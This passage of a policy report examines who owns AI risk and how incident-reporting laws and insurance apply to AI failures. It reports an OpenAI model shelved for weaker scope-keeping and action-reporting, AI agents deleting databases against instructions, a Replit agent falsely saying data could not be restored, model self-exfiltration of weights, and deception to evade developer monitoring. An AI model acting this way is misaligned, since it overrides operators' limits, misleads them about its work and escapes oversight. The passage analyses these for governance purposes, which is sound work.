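Surveys from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other about who is responsible for AI risk. Splunk's *CISO Report 2026* (2026) says that 96% of CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk, which sells security software, surveyed 650 CISOs with a research firm (Oxford Economics, *The CISO Report 2026*, 2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams lead AI protection in 53% of organizations. But only 13% of ISACA's respondents thought the CISO would be ultimately responsible if AI caused harm.

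| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 650 CISOs, July–August 2025 | Whether the CISO is responsible for AI governance and risk management | 96% yes | Splunk and Oxford Economics |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Who leads AI protection | Security teams, 53% | Google paid and helped write the questions |
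| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals, results released in 2026 | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or a serious error | Board or executives 28%, chief information or technology officer 18%, CISO 13%, don't know 20% | ISACA |

These results are compatible because the questions differ. A CISO can share responsibility for AI governance with six colleagues, and can lead the defense of a system without being responsible for everything it does. Respondents also tend to report that their own profession is responsible. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) writes in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, privacy and legal are the functions that most often have primary responsibility, at 22% each. The *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic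 2025*, which IAPP produced with the AI governance company Credo AI, also ranks privacy first among functions gaining such duties, at 57%, compared with 53% for security.

Survey results differ even on who leads AI security alone. In a survey by Acuvity, an AI security company, reported by Security Magazine, chief information officers led AI security in 29% of enterprises and CISOs in 14.5%. The backers of several of these surveys sell products or training to the people they surveyed. The figures may still be accurate, but vendors can benefit from findings that their customers have a large new responsibility or manage it badly.

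IANS, which advises security executives, and the recruiting firm Artico Search surveyed CISOs in April and May 2026. *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* (Naidu, 2026) reports that 74% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk had clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. Clear ownership may reduce risk, but it may also just make CISOs feel better, or be more common in well-run companies that would have had fewer problems anyway. The survey measured confidence, not how many failures each company had or how quickly it fixed them.

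### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a rare public example of a safety finding that stopped a product. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

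Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One covered staying within a task's authorized scope, and the other covered reporting its actions. The deleted-database case is a failure to stay within scope, and the Replit agent's false statement that nobody could restore the data resembles a reporting failure.

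As Kanchwala describes them, neither evaluation depends on an attacker, so a security team using the adversary test would have had no reason to object to the release. Under the violation test, it could have objected to the first result, since an agent that exceeds its authority may alter or destroy records. BizTech's *AI Could Help Security Teams Move Faster, Say Cisco and OpenAI Leaders* (2026) names Drew Hintz as OpenAI's product security lead, so the company apparently gives safety and product security to different people. Google similarly sends bad content to its safety teams and keeps its bounty for security and abuse. The public accounts of the Astra decision don't establish whether Jain could have stopped the release alone or whether she advised executives who then agreed.

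Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. His objection applies however a company divides its teams, because the safety lead and the product manager have the same employer. Inside the company, it still matters whether testers can delay a launch. If they can only send a report to the product manager, the product manager weighs a poor result against the launch date.

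### Central or shared ownership

IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) describes CISOs as emerging leaders of AI governance across their organizations. The practical case for putting security in charge is strong because security staff are often on call, know how to preserve logs and can disable a password at once. When the order tables disappear, the chain should disable the agent's password without waiting to find out whether the agent was attacked or made a mistake.

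Judging whether medical advice is safe or a hiring model is fair takes expertise outside security, and many security teams still have a lot of their own AI work to do. In the IANS survey, about 71% of organizations hadn't yet tested their AI systems by attacking them, and only 15% filtered outputs or had similar guardrails.

Schellman, an audit firm, argues for spreading accountability. It points out that companies already divide responsibility for other serious matters, such as financial controls and data privacy, among IT, security, compliance and legal. The comparison is fair, but those divisions work partly because people mostly agree on where each department's responsibility ends, and they don't agree on this for AI. Deloitte asks who owns the outcome "when everyone owns AI", and recommends clear decision rights and named owners.

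*Building Trust* (2024) recommends separate, parallel structures for AI safety and AI security within one risk management function, with room to collaborate. Cisco's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework* describes a committee of senior executives from engineering, privacy, security, human rights, legal and other functions. A committee like this brings in expertise that the security team lacks and can decide which team owns a kind of failure, but it can't do much during a live incident, such as an agent deleting database tables.

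The furniture chain would do best to give one person on call the power to stop a system, and to divide the work that follows among teams. The person on call could switch off the chatbot's answers about refunds within minutes. The manager responsible for refunds would then supply the correct policy, and an engineer would connect the chatbot to it. The person on call would keep the case open until a named person in another team had accepted it, which the chain failed to do with the agent's password.

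This arrangement could overwhelm the security team. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 errors a day, more than anyone on call can investigate. The chain therefore needs a rule for when to call security, such as when harm is continuing and the owner can't stop it. Under that rule, an old mistake about the height of a table could wait for the engineers. Security would step in if the chatbot were still making a mistaken promise to every customer who asked about refunds and the refunds manager had no way to switch it off.

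## When AI misbehavior must be reported as a cybersecurity incident

After a company stops a misbehaving AI system, it may have to report what happened to an authority, sometimes within a day. The duty to report often depends on a few words in a law's definition of an incident. Some definitions require an unauthorized or unlawful act. Others are based only on what happened to the data or the service, so they also cover accidents. Under the newest laws, which were written for AI, the duty mostly depends on how much harm followed.

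### Laws that require an unauthorized act

For US federal agencies, an incident is either a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority" or a violation of law or policy. The policy test is easier to apply to an AI agent. If an agency's written policy bars AI agents from changing live records, an agent that deletes some has caused an incident, even if its password gave it lawful authority to delete them. An engineer's instruction in a chat window is probably not a policy, so an agency without a written rule has to establish whether the agent had lawful authority.

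Companies listed on US stock exchanges have a separate duty to investors. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require them to disclose a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, a public filing. JD Supra's *SEC Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity* quotes the definition, which covers "an unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's information systems that jeopardizes the same three properties. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision.

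The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will extend reporting to private operators of critical infrastructure, but the rule that puts it into effect isn't final. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft in April 2024 that uses the same phrase as the federal agencies' law, "without lawful authority", and covers only substantial incidents. Operators would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. The final wording may differ from the draft. CISA held town halls on the proposal in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein,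 Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats them as a clue to what will change.

For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily. On CISA's new form, released on November 9, organizations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An AI agent deleting tables by mistake doesn't fit any of these well. "Insider threat" is the closest, but a company that chooses it may lead analysts to look for a disloyal employee.

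American law isn't uniform on this point. A 2021 rule from the federal banking regulators defines a computer-security incident by "actual harm" to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the regulators explained that this includes staff errors and non-malicious software failures. Banks have 36 hours to report the serious ones. A bank whose agent wiped its payment records would therefore not need to determine whether the agent had acted without authority before notifying its regulator.

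### Laws that look at effects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration", or to unauthorized disclosure or access. An organization must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The law covers accidents only if they involve personal data, so deleting a customer list by mistake is a breach, but deleting a price list is not.

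NIS2 is the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors such as energy, transport and health. It defines an incident as any event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that depend on computer networks, whether or not personal data is involved. Organizations have to report only significant incidents, which cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. The early warning has to indicate, where applicable, whether the organization suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but an incident doesn't have to be malicious to be reportable.

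The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, has similar rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It defines an incident as an event "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services. If a bank's AI agent deletes customer accounts during a planned repair, the deletion is still unplanned. Firms must first report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it.

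In both the GDPR and DORA, "security" includes protection from accidents, so a mistake by a company's own software can be a failure of security. DORA takes its definition of security from NIS2, where the word means a system's ability to resist "any event" that may compromise the four properties. The GDPR doesn't define security, but its article on security measures requires organizations to consider the risk of accidental destruction and loss.

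### The Cyber Resilience Act

The laws above mostly apply to organizations that use computer systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but the duty to report began on September 11, 2026, and also covers products already on the market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has abused it without the system owner's permission (definition quoted in Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026). The second is an incident with a severe effect on the product's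 security, which doesn't have to involve a malicious actor. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The Act therefore uses the adversary test for vulnerabilities and something close to the violation test for incidents.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either kind of event, and a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirms that the reporting platform is running. It passes each notice to ENISA and to the relevant national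 computer security incident response teams, the public bodies that help organizations deal with attacks. Because the notice goes only to authorities, which can delay sharing it with one another in exceptional circumstances, Brombach is wrong to describe it as a public report.

Whether AI misbehavior must be reported depends largely on what counts as a product. An assistant that people install on their phones counts, including the remote computing its maker designed for it. A chatbot that exists only on a shop's website probably doesn't. Brombach adds that a fault confined to the manufacturer's development systems matters only if it could compromise products in use.

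### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
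- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers both attacks and accidents. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024), and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Fifteen days is soon enough for that purpose, though much longer than the 24 hours in NIS2.

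It is unclear when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text, gives August 2, 2026. This date may be formally right, because the amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 don't name Article 73 among the parts they postpone. But they do postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without those rules a provider can hardly have a high-risk system to report on. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the practical dates as December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

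Even then, many systems will be exempt. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. A hiring model from 2026 that nobody substantially changes might never come under Article 73. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

The amendments also change who receives reports when the same company develops a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. These reports generally go to the European Commission's AI Office, which then informs the national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this change as part of a shift toward central enforcement.

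### Duties for developers of the largest models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission could begin to fine these developers in August 2026.

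The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply, defines "undue delay" by setting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

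The Code's examples of a cybersecurity breach include "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. The term covers both theft of the model and a model copying itself out of the company, and the same reporting deadline applies to both. Under the adversary test, the second case would count as security only if the model itself could be the adversary. The Code doesn't need to settle whether it can, and leaving the question open was probably right, because a company that finds its weights on an outside server has to do much the same things in either case.

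California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

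- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

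The first is a security failure and the last two are safety failures in the narrow sense, but SB 53 calls them all "safety". Its reporting thresholds are high. If a thief copies a model and nobody is hurt, SB 53 requires no report, while the Code of Practice requires a signatory to report the theft within five days. The fourth item excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, so a developer that finds such behavior in its own evaluations doesn't have to report it. The model must also deceive the developer, so a false statement to a customer, like the Replit agent's about the rollback, doesn't count.

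New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. They report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | What triggers a report | Main deadline | Recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
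| US federal agencies' law | Threat to data "without lawful authority", or a policy violation | Seven days for telling Congress of major incidents | CISA; Congress | In force |
| SEC's Form 8-K rule | Material "unauthorized occurrence" | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors | In force |
| CIRCIA | Substantial incident "without lawful authority", in the draft | 72 hours | CISA | Final rule pending on November 10 |
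| GDPR | Breach of personal data, accidents included | 72 hours | Data protection authority | In force; changes proposed |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team or other authority | In force through national laws |
| DORA | Major unplanned incident | Four hours after classification | Financial supervisor | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | National response team and ENISA | Reporting duty in force |
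| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; ten or two for the worst | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | Practical effect from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Two to 15 days | AI Office | In force |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
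| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 |

### The five cases under these laws

The next table assumes that each law covers the organization involved and that CIRCIA's final rule keeps the draft's definition. The column on AI laws combines Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Article 73 would cover none of the cases, because none of the systems is likely to be high-risk.

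| Case | US incident rules | GDPR | NIS2 and DORA | Cyber Resilience Act (the AI's maker) | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No, on the traditional reading | No | No, on the traditional reading | Arguable for an installed app | Only if serious harm follows |
| Forwarded mail | Yes, if large enough | Yes, unless risk is unlikely | Yes, if large enough | Yes, as an exploited vulnerability | Probably not |
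| Invented refund | No | No | No | No | No |
| Invented package | Yes for the victim's employer, if large enough | Yes, if the thief reaches personal data | Yes for the victim's employer, if large enough | Arguable | Probably not |
| Deleted database | Depends on "authority" | Yes, unless risk is unlikely | Yes, if large enough | Arguable, as a severe incident | Probably not |

The forwarded mail can lead to reports from two companies. If the woman was using a work account, her employer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, because an outsider has read personal data. The assistant's maker has to warn its national response team within 24 hours of learning about the exploit. Neither report replaces the other, and the maker may not hear about the stolen mail until the employer complains.

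Accidents can require even more reports. If a bank's coding agent deletes a large number of customer records, the bank must file three reports under DORA and one under the GDPR. If the agent's maker treats the deletion as a severe incident with its product, the maker must file three more under the Cyber Resilience Act. The total is seven, not counting any reports the bank must make to investors.

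The employer whose passwords were stolen clearly has an incident to report, but it is less clear whether the assistant's maker does. The criminal never touched the assistant, so the maker can argue that nobody exploited a flaw in it. But the Act counts an incident as severe if it could bring malicious code onto a user's systems, and the invented package name did that. An early report would be useful because other assistants may be recommending the same name.

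None of these laws requires anyone to report the invented refund, even if the chatbot makes the same false promise to 100,000 customers, because nobody's data changed and nobody suffered serious physical harm. Consumer law gives those customers a claim against the shop, but no authority learns about the pattern unless somebody complains.

The jailbreak leaves a more serious gap. In this hypothetical case, a user obtains working directions for a poisonous gas, and no law clearly requires the developer to report that. If the user then killed one neighbor with the gas, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice would have ten days to report the death to the AI Office, provided that the model counts as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 would not require a report, because one death is far below its threshold for a catastrophic risk, nobody stole the model's weights, and the model was under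 control, though poorly safeguarded.

### Whether the agent that deleted the database had authority

Under the American rules, whether the database deletion must be reported depends on whether an agent acts without authority when it uses a valid password against its instructions. As with the violation test, that depends on whether the password or the engineer's order defines the agent's authority.

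If a user's password defines their authority, they are authorized to access whatever the password lets them reach. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court decision on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, offers some support for this reading. A police officer had used his own login to look up a license plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the database, even though department policy forbade using it for this purpose.

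On the other reading, authority means permission for the particular act. A decorator may have a key to the whole house but permission to paint only the kitchen. The key doesn't authorize him to paint the study, and it makes little difference whether he misheard the instruction or ignored it. By the same reasoning, the deletion was unauthorized.

*Van Buren* is weaker support than it first appears. The Court was interpreting a criminal law, and a broad reading would have made it a crime for employees to check sports results on a work computer, which is not a risk with a disclosure rule. The police officer was also acting for a purpose of his own, whereas the agent was doing its job as it understood it, though badly.

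For listed companies, the SEC has largely settled the matter in favor of the second reading. Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss* quotes the Commission's view that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even without confirmed malicious activity. The Commission's example is a company accidentally exposing customer data, which differs from a deletion because it gives outsiders access they shouldn't have. But the Commission's general statement isn't limited to exposure, and the definition covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

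In May 2026, a bank's parent company acted on a similar view. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, Community Bank learned on May 5 that somebody had used an unauthorized AI application to process customers' private information, including Social Security numbers. Its parent company, CB, decided on May 7 that the incident was material because of the volume and sensitivity of the information, and filed a Form 8-K on May 11, two business days before the deadline. The filing doesn't describe a hacker. The case is only a partial precedent for the deleted database, however, because the bank had never approved the application, while the furniture company had approved its agent and given it a password.

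The phrase "without lawful authority" in CIRCIA's draft and the federal agencies' law is harder to apply to the deletion. The company had the right to delete its own tables, its own software deleted them, and violating an engineer's order isn't breaking the law. CISA could follow the SEC and treat accidents as unauthorized, but the word "lawful" suggests that the drafters meant people with no legal right to be in the system. The better view is that the deletion is an SEC incident, if it is material, and probably not a CIRCIA incident. A company subject to both rules could reasonably report it to the SEC but not to CISA.

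### The deleted database, hour by hour

Suppose the furniture chain is listed in New York and sells to customers in Europe. An engineer finds the order tables missing at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the security analyst takes until Wednesday morning to trace the deletion to the agent.

The GDPR deadline is nine on Thursday morning, if the chain knew on Monday that personal data was gone. The chain doesn't have to wait for the analyst, because the cause makes no difference. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, gives accidentally deleted data as an example of an availability breach. The chain does have to judge the risk to its customers. Someone who has paid for a bed and whose order has vanished may wait weeks for a refund, which is unpleasant but not grave. The chain could decide not to notify, as long as it records the breach and its reasons. If the lost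 table also held delivery notes about customers' disabilities, notifying would be the safer choice.

The SEC's deadline starts only when the chain decides that the loss is material. Two days of orders are about half a percent of a year's, and the chain may recover some of them from payment records. Most lawyers would probably call that loss immaterial, in which case the chain would not have to file a Form 8-K. A smaller company might decide differently, especially if customers left because of the lost orders.

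NIS2 would probably not apply, since furniture retail isn't one of the sectors it covers. If the same agent had deleted a hospital's appointments, the hospital would have to send an early warning by nine on Tuesday, a day before the analyst finished. If the law required reporting only when there was an attacker, the hospital would have an excuse to wait, and the response team would learn of a real attack a day later.

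A company may have to report an AI agent's mistake even if it never used the agent. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage after the April 2026 deletion and classifies the event as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. PocketOS kept records on behalf of car-rental companies. Under the GDPR, a supplier that does this must tell its customers about a breach without undue delay, and each customer then decides whether to notify an authority. If PocketOS's customers had been European, one mistaken command could have led dozens of them to file notices.

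### One reporting channel or several

Companies have complained about overlapping reporting duties since long before AI agents existed. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists EU rules on networks, finance, personal data, aviation, electricity and other areas that require notices to different authorities, with "similar but not identical" information requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that American utilities may likewise have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones.

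In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA. A company would submit one notice, and the system would pass it to every authority entitled to it, an approach Conventus Law summarizes as "report once, share many." The proposal covers NIS2, the GDPR and DORA, among other laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from an industry association, calls for adding the AI Act, using one template and better aligning the deadlines, because the current deadlines force companies to file premature updates.

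In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a different plan, with an entry point in each country instead of one for the whole EU, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so nothing has changed for companies so far. The choice of plan would matter little to a furniture chain with shops in one country, but a great deal to a developer whose assistant fails in 20 countries at once, unless the cross-border arrangements that the member states also promise work well.

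A single reporting channel would be especially useful for AI failures, because companies often can't classify them in time. With a single form, they could report the loss first and the cause later. A shared channel would also help authorities connect related reports. At present, a data protection authority might hear about forwarded emails while a response team hears about the flaw in the AI assistant that caused the forwarding.

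Recipients of incident reports have different needs. A response team wants technical details within hours so it can warn other targets, and it has little use for a report that a chatbot gave bad advice. The AI Office wants to know whether a model fails in the same way in many places, which may take weeks to find out. Investors need a public document, but notices about unpatched flaws have to stay secret, and a central store of them would itself be worth attacking.

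Reporting AI accidents through the same channel can also make attacks harder to find. Suppose a response team reads 100 early warnings a day, 20 of them about attacks. If the channel adds 300 reports of AI accidents a day, attacks fall from 20% of the total to 5%. The team could sort reports by whether the company ticked the box for suspected malice, but many companies don't know on the first day whether to tick it.

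A portal also doesn't change how each law defines an incident. If a company sends one notice to five authorities, each still has to decide whether the event falls under its own law. A chain that decides the invented refund isn't an incident under any of those laws won't use the portal at all. Changing the deadlines would be a better first step. The Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's limit from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk to people is high. Under that rule, the chain almost certainly wouldn't have to report the lost sofa orders.

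On balance, Europe would benefit from a single confidential form for the first notice. As under NIS2, an incident's effects would trigger the notice, and the company could leave the cause open until it knows it. The follow-up reports should stay separate because an incident response team and an AI regulator need to ask different questions. Disclosure to investors should also stay separate because it has to be public.

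## Which insurance pays for AI errors

A company that has reported an AI failure may also want its insurers to pay for it, and several kinds of policy could apply. Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks, privacy breaches and, in some policies, computer breakdowns. Errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims from customers who lost money because of the company's mistakes. General liability insurance covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Which policy pays, if any, can depend on whether an attacker was involved.

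### What triggers a cyber policy

Cyber policies typically cover a company's own losses, such as lost income, and claims that others bring against it. Each type of coverage has a trigger, an event that must happen before the insurer pays.

A specimen policy from Coalition (2022), an American cyber insurer, distinguishes attacks from breakdowns. A "security failure" is a failure of computer security that leads to lost or altered data, the spread of malicious code, a denial-of-service attack, or use of the insured company's systems "in a manner that is not authorized by you". A "systems failure" is an unintentional, unplanned or unexpected disruption not caused mainly by a security failure. Coalition pays for lost income and data restoration after either kind of failure. It also pays outside claims over content the company publishes, such as defamation, but pays other outside claims only after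 a security failure, a data breach or certain privacy violations, such as breaking the company's own published privacy policy. A company whose software breaks down without an attack can therefore recover its own losses, but usually not what it owes to customers or suppliers.

Wording varies even among one insurer's policies. A form from Beazley (2021) covers data recovery after a security breach or a system failure, but defines a system failure as an "interruption" of computer systems. If the furniture chain's website kept running after the order tables were deleted, Beazley could argue that there was no interruption. Another Beazley wording covers data recovery only after a security breach, so it wouldn't cover an accidental deletion.

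The 2021 form also appears to contain a misprint. Its definition of "unauthorized access or use" includes using computer systems "in an authorized manner". Read literally, this would make the coding agent's use of a valid password a security breach. A court would probably assume that Beazley meant "unauthorized", but it would still have to decide whether the password or the engineer's order defined the agent's authority.

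A policy's limits matter as much as the events that trigger it. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026) sets the same £500,000 limit for interruptions from security breaches and from system failures. Beazley's *2024 2025 Breach Response Policy* (2024), a Canadian schedule, sets a limit of CAD 5 million if the policyholder's own system fails but only CAD 100,000 if a supplier's does. Many companies rent their AI from a supplier, so the smaller limit could apply when a chatbot stops working.

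### Claims for mistakes and injuries

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance doesn't require an attacker. An older technology policy form from Beazley (2016) covers claims arising from a "negligent act, error or omission" that makes a product fail to serve its intended purpose. Technology E&O is for companies that sell software or technical services, while professional liability covers people who sell expertise, such as architects and accountants. A business that sells other things, such as a furniture shop, may not have either kind of coverage.

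Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* assigns a chatbot's leak of personal information to cyber or privacy insurance and says that hallucinated advice may be an errors and omissions (E&O) loss. This resembles the violation test, because a chatbot can leak information even if nobody attacks it.

E&O insurance pays only when someone makes a claim against the policyholder. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the cost of rebuilding it was PocketOS's own loss, which falls under a cyber policy. If the car-rental companies that relied on PocketOS had sued over its service, their claims would have fallen under technology E&O.

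General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. These policies usually don't count data as property, so of the five cases, general liability mainly matters for the jailbreak, and only if the gas hurts somebody.

### Silent cover

Until recently, most of these policies neither included nor excluded AI losses, a situation called "silent AI". The insurer has to treat an AI loss under such a policy like any other loss. If an E&O policy covers negligent advice and doesn't mention AI, the policyholder can argue that it covers negligent advice from a chatbot.

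*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when ordinary property and casualty policies paid for hacking losses that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

A policy that doesn't mention AI helps the policyholder only if the loss fits the policy's other terms. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, an alert from the law firm Shumaker, warns that an insurer can reject an AI claim without any new wording, for instance by arguing that the policy covers cyber incidents but not hallucinations or poor business output. The insurer might also argue that the injury wasn't an accident because the company deployed the AI intentionally. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that finds that policies that don't mention AI could also leave claims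 in dispute between cyber and E&O insurers.

### The new exclusions

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, published optional AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, Verisk wanted to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". The three main general liability forms differ in scope:

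- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to products and completed operations, the cover a builder relies on after finishing a job.

Insurers adopted the forms quickly. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filing records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The figures don't show how many businesses lost coverage, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't put it into every policy. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states may also account for 40 records.

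The phrase "arising out of" can be read broadly. A builder might use a chatbot for one estimate and do everything else without AI. If that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could use the exclusion to deny the whole claim.

But the exclusions in these forms would matter mainly in one of the five cases, the jailbreak, because a family suing over a death from the gas would be making the kind of claim that general liability insurance covers. Even without them, that insurance would probably not have paid for the forwarded mail, the invented refund, the stolen passwords or the deleted records.

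W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion has a greater effect on ordinary AI errors, because Berkley intends it for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. An E&O policy with this exclusion would probably not pay for the invented refund, even if the shop had been careless. Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE among other insurers that have developed wording to restrict AI claims. Chubb's guide, by contrast, describes AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils".

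Cyber policies have changed less, according to Maschke, Nelson and Simek, who write in *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* that these policies aren't the issue "yet". But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* includes cyber among the forms that most insurers are narrowing.

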